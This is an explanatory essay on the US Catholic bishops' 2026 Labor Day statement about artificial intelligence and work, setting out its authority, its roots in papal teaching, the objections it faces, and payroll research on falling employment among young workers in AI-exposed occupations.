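# The US Catholic bishops' 2026 call to protect low-wage and young workers as AI changes work

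## What the bishops said in September 2026

The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) is the national assembly of the country's Catholic bishops. Each year, before Labor Day, the first Monday of September, the chairman of its committee on domestic justice publishes a short statement on work. Archbishop Shelton Fabre's *Labor Day Statement 2026* concerns young people and "vulnerable communities" in an economy that artificial intelligence (AI) is changing. It has five paragraphs and eight notes. The conference released it on September 1, as Christian (2026) reported in *Labor Day a call to build communion, equity amid challenges of AI*, but it is dated September 7, Labor Day.

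Fabre relies throughout on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI and the human person. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, and readers cite it by paragraph number. *Magnifica Humanitas* belongs to Catholic social teaching, the Church's moral teaching on work, property, the state and the economy, which Catholics usually date from 1891.

### Who spoke, and with what authority

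Fabre, the Archbishop of Louisville, Kentucky, wrote as chairman of the Committee on Domestic Justice and Human Development. The committee promotes Catholic social teaching in the United States and speaks up for the poor in public policy, according to *How to Cover the Catholic Church* (Filteau and Cipolla, 2008), a guide for journalists produced by the bishops' conference. The bishops elected Fabre chairman in November 2024 by 158 votes to 81, over Bishop Kevin Sweeney of Paterson. USCCB chairmen first serve a year as chairman-elect, so Fabre's three-year term began after the November 2025 assembly, and the 2026 statement was his first for Labor Day.

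A committee chairman issues a statement under his own signature, without a vote of the other bishops. Bishop Robert Barron, who led two of the conference's committees, described the practice in Word on Fire's *A Glimpse into the World of USCCB Committees* (2025). As chair, he signed declarations on pending legislation and voiced the Church's concern about AI. He wrote that committees exist to help individual bishops serve their people.

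The full body of bishops has to vote before the conference can speak for all of them, according to Intermountain Catholic's *A look at the inner workings*. A pastoral letter, the form the bishops have used for major teaching documents, needs yes votes from two-thirds of all eligible bishops, including those who don't attend. In Filteau and Cipolla's example, 269 bishops are eligible, so a letter needs 180 votes. If 240 attend and vote 175 to 65 in favor, the result stays undecided until the absent bishops vote by mail.

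In *Apostolos Suos* (1998), Pope John Paul II set a stricter test for a conference's doctrinal declaration to count as authentic teaching. Either every member bishop must approve it, or two-thirds must approve it in plenary assembly and Rome must then confirm it. Catholics in the conference's territory must adhere to such teaching "with a sense of religious respect". A committee cannot issue it, and the conference cannot delegate the task to one.

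A Catholic can therefore dispute Fabre's account of the job market without contradicting any binding teaching of the US bishops. The economic claims are only as strong as the research cited in the notes. But Fabre takes most of the moral claims from Leo XIV, and an encyclical has the pope's authority whoever repeats it.

People have long mistaken statements by bishops' committees for statements by the full conference, and bishops have complained about it. *Bishops Mull Restructuring* (Hitchcock, 1999) covered a debate at the bishops' November 1998 assembly. It appeared in the *Adoremus Bulletin*, a journal that had attacked one committee document on church design. Bishop David Foley told the assembly that people "on the street" were making this mistake. Archbishop Daniel Pilarczyk suggested printing a notice of a document's status inside its cover, and Archbishop William Levada asked whether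 committees should issue statements at all.

News editors still attribute chairmen's statements to the bishops as a whole. EWTN News headlined Arnold's report on the 2026 statement *U.S. bishops focus on young people, artificial intelligence in Labor Day message*, although the report clearly attributes the words to Fabre. The USCCB's own one-page summary, *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly presents the 2025 Labor Day statement and a letter by six chairmen as conference positions. In practice, then, a chairman's statement serves as the conference's public position on a subject, even though the bishops as a body never adopted it.

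Fabre's statement on AI and work does not have the standing of a message the bishops issue together, such as their 2025 special pastoral message on immigration. At their assembly on November 18, 2026, the bishops voted on a new book of Mass readings, a resolution on diocesan financial reporting and revised investment guidelines, according to *Young adults, AI, migrants, racial justice and updated pro-life plan* (Smith, 2026). They also approved a message to Pope Leo that mentioned the pastoral message on immigration and a new task force on AI, according to *In Baltimore, US bishops launch work on Church's 'construction sites' of hope* (Smith, 2026).

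### The economy and the young

Fabre opens with the dignity of work, which Catholics believe is a way to take part in God's creation as well as to earn a living. Fabre then writes that the usual indicators point to economic growth, but hiring has slowed, especially for people already out of work, and unemployment remains high among Black workers. Roughly a quarter of the labor force are low-wage workers. Most of them are people of color, and 72% lack a stable and secure job. Over 70% of Americans think that they or others cannot afford children, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier.

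Each study sets its own pay threshold for "low-wage" work. Fabre does not give one, and Arnold reports a threshold of $35,000 a year or less.

Fabre first mentions AI in the seventh sentence, saying people fear it will raise unemployment and leave fewer jobs that can support a family. Fabre makes firmer claims about young people, writing that they "have been the most impacted so far" and feel the most anxiety about what AI will do to their work. The claims about jobs and anxiety rest on separate research. Fabre does not give an age range for "young people" or explain whether "impacted" means lost jobs, fewer openings or lower pay.

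The USCCB's press office used stronger words in *Archbishop Fabre Encourages All To Be 'Builders of Communion'*, describing a difficult economy "further threatened by artificial intelligence which is already impacting the job market".

Six of the eight notes cite research or polling:

- On hiring and Black unemployment, the *June 2026 Jobs Day Analysis* of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies.
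- On insecure low-wage jobs, *Employment Stability and Security of Low-Wage Workers in the United States* (January 2026), by Mathieu Despard and colleagues at Washington University's Center for Social Development.
- On the racial makeup of low-wage work, *Segregation in the Low-Wage Workforce* (October 2024), from WorkRise, an initiative of the Urban Institute.
- On the cost of children, Brigham Young University's *2025 American Family Survey*.
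- On young people and jobs, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (November 2025), a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.
- On young people's anxiety, the Harvard Youth Poll of December 2025 and a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026.

The other two notes refer to paragraphs of the encyclical.

Fabre's opening paragraph discusses low-wage and young workers together, but he cites research on AI's effect on employment only for the young. His figures on low-wage workers describe insecurity and race, not the effects of AI. The statement's case that AI is hurting low-wage workers comes from the pope.

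Research on AI and jobs often starts from AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. A high score does not show that anyone lost a job.

### The risks to workers

In the second paragraph, Fabre discusses *Magnifica Humanitas*. Following Leo XIV, he acknowledges that AI brings new opportunities but warns that it could make an "anti-human" vision seem normal. He writes that AI systems can imitate human intelligence but never replace it, because they cannot feel, love, discern or receive grace. He adds that AI is not morally neutral and may create new forms of exclusion.

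Fabre then lists risks to workers, drawn from the encyclical. People who keep their jobs may face de-skilling (the loss of skill and judgment when a system takes over the demanding part of a task), surveillance, rigid and repetitive tasks, and less agency and creativity. The other risks are unemployment, job insecurity, concentrated power and growing inequality.

The risks to people who keep their jobs matter a good deal in low-wage work, where employers may start using software to assign, schedule, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers well before any robot or chatbot takes over the job. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Fabre does not use the term, but surveillance and rigid tasks are among critics' complaints about the practice.

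Fabre also writes that AI relies on low-wage workers who are often hidden, endure harsh conditions and are caught in an "exploitative supply chain". Among them are data workers, whom companies pay to label data, rate AI answers or moderate content. He gives no figures and names no company or country here.

He contrasts this with the pope's call to design systems centered on the human person and "not solely on performance". On this view, a just economy requires growth that includes everyone and protection for the most vulnerable, and it can't be measured by profit alone.

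### What Fabre asked for

The requests take up one sentence of the fourth paragraph, where Fabre introduces them as tasks that "may seem daunting". They are:

- just development of AI systems, with worker participation, transparency and accountability;
- protection of good jobs;
- retraining where needed;
- correction of the power imbalances that technology makes worse.

Fabre names no bill, agency, technical standard or deadline. The word "safeguards" comes from the headline of a report in the National Catholic Reporter, an independent newspaper (Fraga, 2026, *As AI shapes work, US bishops urge safeguards*). Fabre doesn't use it, and the closest word in his text is "Safeguarding", in the encyclical's subtitle. "Safeguards" is a convenient label, but it suggests something more definite than Fabre's sentence contains.

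The statement applies participation, transparency and accountability to the *development* of AI, but Fabre does not say whether development includes how an employer sets up and uses a system. If it covers only the companies that build AI, this part of the statement would do little for a warehouse worker whose employer buys finished scheduling software. The broader reading would give that worker a claim to be heard. It also fits the rest of the statement better, since surveillance and repetitive tasks arise where people use AI.

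"Good jobs" is just as vague. Elsewhere in the statement, Fabre expresses concern for stable, secure jobs that can support a family, which is probably the best guide to what he means. But protecting good jobs could mean keeping existing positions, or it could mean keeping pay and conditions decent as those positions change, and an employer could easily do one without the other. Fabre also doesn't say who would pay for retraining, who would qualify or what jobs it would lead to.

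Fabre calls protecting the human person and the dignity of work a "shared responsibility", a phrase from the encyclical. He says the duty falls on government and business as much as on unions, civil society and the Church, and he invites everyone to be a partner, but he does not give any partner a specific task. Fraga describes the statement more narrowly, as a call to US Catholics.

As encouragement, Fabre notes that the Church has faced such a change before, when Pope Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution with the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. He adds that much of *Economic Justice for All*, the US bishops' 1986 pastoral letter on the economy, remains relevant. The statement closes with the hope that innovation will benefit everyone, "not just a few".

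### What had changed since 2025

The conference's committees had taken up AI and work before. In June 2025 six chairmen sent Congress a letter, *Artificial Intelligence: Principles and Priorities*, which the conference announced in *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. The letter covered family life, labor and the economy, health care, education, politics, warfare, energy and the environment. On labor, the chairmen asked for human oversight of employment decisions driven by AI. These include decisions employers make with automated hiring tools, software that screens, ranks, interviews or rejects job applicants.

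That request was narrower and more usable than any in the 2026 statement. It went to a body that can pass laws, and it concerned an identifiable kind of decision. A legislator could begin drafting a law from it, but would still have to decide how much a human reviewer must do for the oversight to be real.

Three months later, Archbishop Borys Gudziak, Fabre's predecessor as committee chairman, devoted the whole Labor Day message to AI. The table compares his *Labor Day Statement 2025* (Gudziak, 2025) with Fabre's text.

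| | Gudziak, 2025 | Fabre, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Vatican source on AI | *Antiqua et Nova*, the Holy See's document on AI | *Magnifica Humanitas* |
| Groups of special concern | Immigrant workers, farm laborers, low-wage earners, young people | Young people, low-wage workers, Black workers and other people of color |
| Workers' say | A part in business and policy decisions, especially through unions and worker centers | Participation in the just development of AI |
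| Openness of AI systems | No request | Transparency and accountability |
| Help for workers at risk | Protection from exploitation, and a social safety net | Protection of good jobs, and retraining where needed |
| Role of government | A "sound legal and regulatory framework" | One of several partners with shared responsibility |
| Labor behind AI | Not mentioned | Hidden low-wage workers in an exploitative supply chain |

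Gudziak had already raised some of the 2026 concerns. He warned of de-skilling, displacement and concentrated wealth and power, and mentioned young people looking for entry-level jobs. Fabre made young people the main focus, citing research in the notes, and added concern for the people whose labor goes into AI systems. The requests for transparency, accountability and retraining are also new to the Labor Day statements on AI.

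Fabre also does not repeat Gudziak's direct call for government regulation. Gudziak named unions and worker centers as the channel for workers' views. Fabre affirms papal support for unions and lists them among the partners, but gives them no specific part in decisions about AI. He also says less about AI's benefits. Gudziak mentioned vaccines, medicines and diagnosis, while Fabre has only a clause about "new opportunities".

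The absence of a call for regulation in the statement does not show that the bishops changed their policy. The statement is short, and a new chairman wrote it. The bishops also set up their AI task force in September 2026, and its chairman, Bishop Oscar Cantú of San José, told the November assembly that the task force intends to press for safeguards in public policy, according to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church's efforts to address AI* (2026).

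## The Catholic teaching on work behind the statement

Fabre's requests rest on an argument that popes have developed since 1891. Work expresses a person's dignity as well as providing a living, so an economy should serve the people who work in it. An employer reverses this order by using technology to raise profit in ways that eliminate people's jobs or reduce their say over their own work. Governments, unions and firms therefore share a duty to limit such uses of technology.

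Most of the argument comes from three encyclicals. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII responded to the poverty of factory workers in Europe. John Paul II marked the letter's ninetieth anniversary with *Laborem Exercens*, which explains at length why work matters to the person who does it. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, May 15, 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

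The US bishops applied the teaching to their own country in *Economic Justice for All* (1986). The full conference adopted that pastoral letter by 225 votes to 9, so it has more authority than Fabre's own statement.

### Work and the person

In *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II (1981) distinguished two senses of "work". In the objective sense, work is what people do and the tools they use, from plowing to electronics. In the subjective sense, it is the activity of a person who can plan, decide and take responsibility. A surgeon and a cleaner do different work in the objective sense, and John Paul II accepted that people may value their tasks differently. But he held that the dignity of work comes mainly from the person doing it. He pointed out that Jesus spent most of his life at a carpenter's bench, whereas the ancient world thought manual labor fit only for slaves. He concluded that work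 is "for man" and not man "for work".

In Catholic teaching, work helps people become "more a human being", lets them support a family and adds to what a society passes on. John Paul II acknowledged that work can be unpleasant and warned that employers and governments can use it to degrade people. A job that pays adequately can therefore still be bad for the worker if it leaves no room for judgment or initiative.

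Leo XIII began from the idea that labor is both personal, because a worker's strength belongs to the worker, and necessary, because the poor have no other way to live. If labor were only personal, a worker would be free to accept any wage, or none. Because it is also necessary, he argued, a wage must support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", whatever the contract says. He thought a worker who accepts less out of need, or from fear of something worse, is a victim of injustice.

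He was answering the view that an employer who pays the agreed wage has no further duty. His reply is also relevant when an employer makes monitoring software a condition of the job, because a worker may sign and accept the software even if the terms are unfair.

### What the economy is for

Leo XIII condemned employers who treat people "as mere instruments for money-making". John Paul II expanded this into a general rule that labor has priority over capital (the machines, money and other means of production). In no. 15 of *Laborem Exercens*, he calls this priority a "postulate of the order of social morality" and applies it to both private and collective ownership. He thought the error of early capitalism could return wherever people treat workers as equipment. For example, a manager makes this error by considering only whether a clerk or a software license costs less.

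The priority of labor is compatible with private property. Leo XIII defended property as a natural right and rejected socialism, partly because it would take workers' savings from their wages. Catholic teaching pairs this right with the "universal destination of goods", the principle that God meant the earth's goods for everyone. Owners therefore have duties to people who own little.

In practice, most people get a share of those goods through wages. John Paul II therefore treated the just wage as the key test of whether an economic system is fair. He wrote that an adult with a family should be paid enough to establish the family, maintain it and give it some security. A society could meet that standard through a single wage or through family allowances. Fabre's concern about Americans who cannot afford children comes from this part of the teaching.

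In *Economic Justice for All*, the US bishops asked what an economy does for people, what it does to them and how they take part in it. By including participation, they made both workers' income and their influence over economic decisions matters of justice. They also applied the teaching to the Church as an employer, as Mayer (2026) recalled in *On Labor Day, 1986 pastoral letter and AI reinforce Catholic Church's duty*.

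Leo XIV takes the same view of economic growth. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he writes that development is truly human when it centers on people rather than on accumulating wealth (no. 83). Higher consumption for some is not truly human development if it burdens others.

### Technology as ally and enemy

When John Paul II wrote in 1981, companies were bringing microprocessors and automation into many kinds of production. He called technology the worker's ally, because it makes work easier and faster and often improves the product. But he thought it could become "almost his enemy" in any of these cases:

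- mechanization takes away a worker's satisfaction, creativity and responsibility;
- it deprives many workers of their jobs;
- it reduces people to serving the machine.

Unemployment is only one item on this list, which helps explain why Fabre gives so much attention to people who keep their jobs. The wording of his warnings about de-skilling, surveillance and rigid tasks predates the encyclical and appears in paragraph 67 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the document on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025.

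Leo XIV also takes up Pope Francis's idea of a "technocratic paradigm", the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. *Magnifica Humanitas* warns that this habit reduces people to "mere cogs" (no. 92). John Paul II had used the same image for workers under excessive bureaucratic centralization. The popes thus object to treating workers this way, whether through state planning or company software.

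Leo XIV also denies that AI is a neutral tool that only its users can make good or bad. In no. 104 of the encyclical, quoted in Catholic Stand's commentary of the same title, *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that "every technical tool embodies choices and priorities". Those choices include what a system measures, ignores and optimizes, so on this view moral responsibility begins with the design. For example, if a developer designs scheduling software to keep labor costs as low as possible and leaves out workers' childcare needs, the software will produce schedules that disregard those needs, even if no manager means any harm.

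Leo XIV also writes in no. 95 that large companies, rather than states, often control platforms, data and computing power, and that this concentrated power tends to escape public oversight. He extends the principle of the universal destination of goods to algorithms, patents and data, and argues in no. 108 that people should manage data as a common good. In no. 110 he calls for "disarming" AI, which Catholic Stand explains as freeing it from monopolistic control and from the race to build ever-larger models.

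Fabre's request to correct power imbalances is milder than treating data as a common good, which would challenge the business model of many AI companies. The pope is also concerned about the hidden workers behind AI (no. 173).

### Who has to set the limits

Leo XIII wrote that public authority must step in when harm threatens a class of people and "can in no other way be met or prevented". He said the poor had a special claim to protection because the rich have other ways to protect themselves. But he thought a law should go no further than the remedy requires. For working hours and factory safety, he preferred that associations or boards set the rules, with the state's backing if necessary. He considered workers' unions the most important of these associations.

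Later popes called this approach subsidiarity. It holds that a higher authority should leave smaller groups to do what they can for themselves, and should help when they cannot. Critics of government often cite the principle against state regulation, but a dominant platform can also take decisions away from local groups. Catholic Stand points out that Leo XIV, in nos. 71 and 72, applies the principle to private technology companies, which in practice have become the "highest level" and monopolize data and decisions.

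John Paul II also held that responsibility for workers extends beyond the direct employer to what he called the "indirect employer". The direct employer signs the contract with the worker. Indirect employers are the other people and institutions that shape its terms, above all the state, but also international bodies and powerful companies. By this definition, a firm that sells scheduling software to warehouses is an indirect employer of the people whose hours the software sets. The warehouse owner is still responsible for treating those workers fairly and cannot simply blame the vendor.

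John Paul II held that the state has the main responsibility for employment policy. He wanted overall planning to prevent unemployment, but he opposed "onesided centralization" and insisted on room for private initiative. He derived the duty to pay unemployment benefits from the right to life and subsistence, so he did not regard them as charity. He called unions "an indispensable element of social life" and thought that people in every profession could use them.

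Catholic teaching thus already gives the state, employers and unions different duties, and Fabre could have named them without going beyond his sources.

### The encyclical's practical demands

Leo XIV comes closest to proposing policy in two paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In no. 156 he asks that each introduction of AI come with "verifiable measures" on employment, retraining and participation. In no. 164 he asks that decisions be understandable, contestable and subject to oversight.

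Asking for measures with each *introduction* of AI puts a duty on the employer who adopts a system as well as on the company that built it. This supports the broader reading of Fabre's request for worker participation in AI's "development", which includes the workplaces that use a system.

To meet the "verifiable" standard, a company would also need evidence, not just good intentions or a press release about new opportunities. It could publish how many people it employed before and after the change, how many it retrained and how many of those found suitable work. It could also record what workers said during consultation and what managers changed as a result. Governments, unions and firms would still have to settle which figures count, who checks them and what happens when a company falls short.

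The standards in no. 164 protect people in different ways. Take a delivery driver who loses access to an app:

- The decision is *understandable* if the driver can learn the actual reason for it.
- It is *contestable* if the driver can challenge it before someone with the power to reverse it.
- It is *subject to oversight* if a responsible person or body checks how the system treats drivers in general.

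A company can meet one standard and fail another by explaining its decision but offering no appeal, which leaves the driver out of work. Individual appeals may also miss a pattern across thousands of cases, because drivers don't see each other's records. Leo XIV gives a reason to look for such patterns in no. 80, where he warns of "opaque algorithms that perpetuate prejudice and discrimination" and calls for public oversight of data and technology.

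Fabre asks for "transparency and accountability", which cover explanation and oversight fairly well but at most imply a right to challenge a decision. That right may be the most important of the protections for someone whose pay depends on the outcome, and Fabre should have named it.

### Why a young person's job matters

In no. 167, on young people, Leo XIV cites *Sons and Daughters of the Light* (1996), the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' plan for ministry with young adults (note 169). The bishops approved the plan unanimously, according to the Diocese of Camden's page about it of the same title.

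The plan describes work as a major influence on a young adult's identity and a place where friendships form. The bishops recognized that many people work simply to pay for food and housing, and that many accept less fulfilling jobs because they need the money. They still encouraged young adults to look for meaning in their work and to ask what God was calling them to do. They defined young adults, a term Fabre left undefined, as people in their late teens, twenties and thirties.

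The bishops' committee on the laity spent three years on the plan, holding listening sessions with young adults and surveying diocesan offices. These methods are suited to learning what young people hope for and worry about, but not to measuring how many jobs a technology removes. The bishops also wrote the plan long before today's AI. In citing it, Leo XIV draws on its account of what young people lose without work.

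John Paul II made a related point in 1981, when he called unemployment an evil in all cases, but "particularly painful" for young people who have trained for work and cannot find any. He said it frustrates their wish to take on responsibility.

### Would the teaching survive the end of wage labor?

A commentary in Catholic Stand objects on theological grounds to the encyclical's treatment of work. It argues that Leo XIV falls back on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", such as employment, fair pay and workers' rights, which all assume that people normally work for wages. According to the commentary, defending jobs will help little if AI ends the need for most human labor. It argues instead for an account based on Genesis, where God puts the first human being in a garden to till it and keep it. Under that account, care, stewardship and worship would still count as work if paid jobs disappeared.

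The older teaching already has more room for unpaid work than the objection implies. John Paul II opens *Laborem Exercens* by defining work as any human activity that people can recognize as work, manual or intellectual, "whatever its nature or circumstances". He bases his account on Genesis and discusses the work of raising children, which he thought deserved support through allowances or grants. In *Sons and Daughters of the Light*, the US bishops also count volunteering as work.

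The commentary also criticizes Leo XIV for treating the crisis of work and the crisis of identity as separate problems. But the text he cites in a footnote to no. 167 connects them directly, by presenting work as shaping a young person's identity. This weakens the criticism, though a footnote is a limited answer to a complaint about the whole chapter.

The objection is stronger on income. The just wage, union bargaining and retraining all depend on having an employer. Without one, most people would lose their wages, which John Paul II considered their practical means of access to the goods of the earth. Catholic teaching would still support their claim to a share of those goods, since he based unemployment benefits on the right to subsistence. Leo XIV's extension of common goods to data and algorithms suggests where some of that share might come from. But neither principle settles whether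 people should receive a basic income, shares in AI companies or free public services.

The older categories in Catholic teaching on work remain useful for people who depend on wages. A worker facing an unfair schedule needs bargaining power now, even if wage labor eventually disappears. The teaching is better developed for a long transition away from wage labor than for a world in which few people have jobs.

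### Would limits hurt the poor?

Free-market Catholics raise a different objection. Automation lowers production costs, and competition leads firms to pass some of the savings on to customers. Poor families gain most from cheaper necessities because necessities take up a larger share of their income. Growth also creates jobs that nobody can identify in advance. Rules that slow automation may protect people who already have jobs while raising prices for everyone else and discouraging firms from hiring.

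The US bishops heard this kind of argument in 1984, while they were preparing *Economic Justice for All*. A lay commission led by former Treasury secretary William Simon and the philosopher Michael Novak published *Toward the Future*, which defended enterprise and economic growth as ways to help the poor.

Free-market Catholics can find support in the encyclicals too. Leo XIII wanted laws to go no further than necessary, so anyone proposing a limit on AI has to show that the harm is real and that milder remedies would fail. John Paul II expected the technological changes of his time to bring "relief and hope" to millions living in poverty, even as they put skilled workers out of work. His later encyclical *Centesimus Annus* (1991) recognized the legitimate role of profit.

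Leo XIV writes in no. 93 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI and related innovations "can greatly serve integral human development", meaning development that includes a person's moral, social and spiritual life as well as income. In no. 156 he asks for measures to accompany AI's introduction rather than a ban. An employer could automate a task and still consult the staff and retrain those who lose their positions.

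The popes disagree with many free-market thinkers about who should bear the losses that come with economic gains. If a thousand customers each save a dollar and one cashier loses a livelihood, society may gain overall. Leo XIV would still ask what happened to the cashier, because he does not accept progress that shifts its burdens onto the most disadvantaged (no. 84). His objection is moral, so evidence about average prices cannot refute it.

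Evidence does matter when choosing a remedy. A month-long consultation may cost little, while a ban on layoffs could discourage hiring and hurt the young people it was meant to help. The free-market objection is therefore stronger against some ways of protecting jobs than against others.

### Moral principles and policy judgments

Other critics doubt that bishops should discuss the job market at all, since ordination doesn't make them experts in labor economics or software. The popes concede much of this. John Paul II wrote that the Church's task is not "to analyze scientifically" how technological change will affect society, but to defend workers' dignity and rights, condemn violations of them and help guide change. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV also writes that any statement about AI "risks becoming quickly outdated" (no. 98).

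The Second Vatican Council, the worldwide assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, told lay Catholics in *Gaudium et Spes* not to expect their pastors to have a concrete solution to every problem. The council gave lay people the main responsibility for bringing moral principles into their own fields of work.

In *Economic Justice for All*, the US bishops distinguished moral principles from recommendations for applying them. They taught as a principle that people have a right to employment, and they recommended ways to honor it, including more job training and fiscal and monetary policies aimed at full employment. They said these recommendations were "prudential judgments", which apply principles to particular circumstances and do not have the same authority as the principles. A Catholic could accept the right to employment and still argue that a particular program would waste money.

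This distinction is harder to apply in practice. Before condemning a violation of workers' rights, a bishop has to know that it happened, which is a question of fact. Catholics can also misuse the distinction by calling any teaching they dislike a prudential judgment and then ignoring the principle behind it. Someone who rejects a bishop's proposed remedy still has to say how else to meet the obligation.

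Fabre's short text contains moral principles, claims of fact and policy judgments. His call for retraining is a policy judgment, and its value depends on whether people who complete a course find decent work. If they don't, bishops should stop recommending retraining, but employers and governments will still have obligations to the people who lost their jobs.

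## Young workers and the first job

Fabre supports his claim that young people "have been the most impacted so far" with one source, the November 2025 version of a Stanford study of payroll records. His claim is broader than the study's finding that, since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those occupations has held steady or grown. Economists still dispute how much of this difference is due to AI, and some researchers using other data have found little or no effect.

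### Why AI might hurt beginners, or help them

The argument that AI hurts beginners is based on the kind of knowledge they have. New graduates mostly have codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and manuals. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and rarely write down. Developers train language models on text, so the models cover much more of what a new graduate knows than of what an experienced worker knows.

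A junior analyst might summarize reports and write first drafts for a senior colleague to check. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggested that AI may be automating tasks like these, which can be codified and checked, and which used to justify hiring juniors. The senior colleague still has to judge the result and deal with the client, and may now get more done.

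Employers can also cut junior staff without layoffs by hiring fewer beginners. Training beginners costs money, and rivals may hire them away afterward. A firm that stops hiring juniors therefore saves money at first but will later have fewer experienced people of its own.

Other economists expect AI to help beginners. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Fairlie and Wu note that AI could raise productivity and reduce the expertise needed to enter an occupation. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford payroll study, had earlier found evidence that AI can help beginners. For *Generative AI at Work* (2025), he, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents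 worked faster and better, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

AI can make beginners more productive and still leave fewer of them with jobs. Suppose ten new agents together handle 1,000 calls a day, and an AI assistant lets each handle 25% more. Eight agents can now do the same work. The company will keep all ten only if it has about 1,250 calls a day to answer, perhaps because better service attracts more customers. The payroll researchers found falling employment among young workers in customer service, among other occupations.

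### The payroll study

ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, handles pay for more than 26 million workers. The August 12, 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. Its main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. In the 2025 version, the main sample included 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly household survey, reaches only about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

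The researchers matched each job title to an occupation and gave each occupation an AI exposure score. Their main scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether language models could greatly shorten the time a task takes. The Stanford team then sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

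The five groups contain equal numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the most exposed fifth of occupations made up 38.3% of employment in a similar ADP sample in November 2022, and the least exposed fifth made up 6.4%. The lab updates the results monthly on a public dashboard.

A second measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It separates automating use, in which people hand a task to the AI, from complementary use, in which they work with it on the task. Claude itself classifies the conversations, and people who use other companies' models may behave differently.

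The revised paper presents six findings:

- The researchers saw no economy-wide job displacement. Employment in the sample grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
- Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group elsewhere. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.
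- The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
- Firms mainly hired fewer young people. Separations, which include both quitting and dismissal, fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.
- The declines occurred mostly in occupations with a lot of automating use. Where complementary use was common, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.
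- Base pay changed much less than employment did.

The finding on automating use is the researchers' most direct evidence that AI plays a part. They put automating, complementary and overall use into one calculation to see which went with falling employment. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher in automating use. This link weakened steadily with age. For workers aged 41 to 49, greater complementary use went with growth about 2.4 points higher.

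The finding on pay is less certain, because base salary leaves out bonuses, overtime, tips and company shares. AI may also push pay in opposite directions. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that when technology takes over an occupation's simpler tasks, fewer people work in it but those who remain earn more, and that when it takes over the expert tasks, pay falls and more people can do the job. If both are happening at once, average pay may hardly change.

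### Two figures, 16% and 19%

The version that Fabre cites reported a 16% relative decline, and the revision reports 19%. The researchers calculated the two figures in different ways, so the difference does not necessarily mean that young workers lost another three points in nine months.

| | November 2025 version | August 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 16% | 19% |
| Last month of data | September 2025 | June 2026 |
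| Comparison | Most exposed occupations with the least exposed fifth, within the same firms | Two most exposed fifths with the other three, across the whole sample |
| Adjustment | Removes changes that affected a firm's young workers as a whole | None |
| Same method, July 2025 data | 13% | 15% |

The 19% figure compares two employment trends among 22- to 25-year-olds. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100,000 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89,000 at the end. There would have been about 110,000 if employment had grown as it did in the less exposed occupations, so the actual number is 19% lower. A little over half of the gap comes from jobs that disappeared, and the rest from growth that didn't happen.

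The 16% figure came from a regression, a statistical method for separating influences that occur together. It compared occupations within each firm and removed the effect of anything that changed the firm's employment of young people in all occupations. For example, if a software company cut all its junior posts after losing a major customer, those cuts would not count as an effect of AI.

This adjusted estimate has become less reliable. The researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in some missing titles. When they applied their first version's sample rules to data through June 2026, they found a decline of about 5% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, too small to distinguish from chance, and a statistically significant decline of about 12% in the next most exposed fifth. With looser sample rules, both declines were significant, at roughly 7% and 11%.

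The revision came out before Fabre's statement, so he could have cited it. His text does not depend on the 16% figure, because he gives no percentage. But the newer version reports a larger gap and a clear finding against general job loss, and it contains a franker discussion of the doubts.

### Which young workers

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell about 2% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40. The trend for young workers varied by occupation. By September 2025, employment of young software developers was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, but employment of young home health aides had grown faster than that of their older colleagues.

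The problem extends beyond graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a college degree, young workers also lost ground in the most exposed jobs. The gap there extended to workers as old as 30, so a few years of experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks are among the exposed workers who can't easily do their jobs from home. The study is therefore more relevant to the bishops' concern for low-wage workers than headlines about young programmers suggest, although the researchers did not sort workers by wage.

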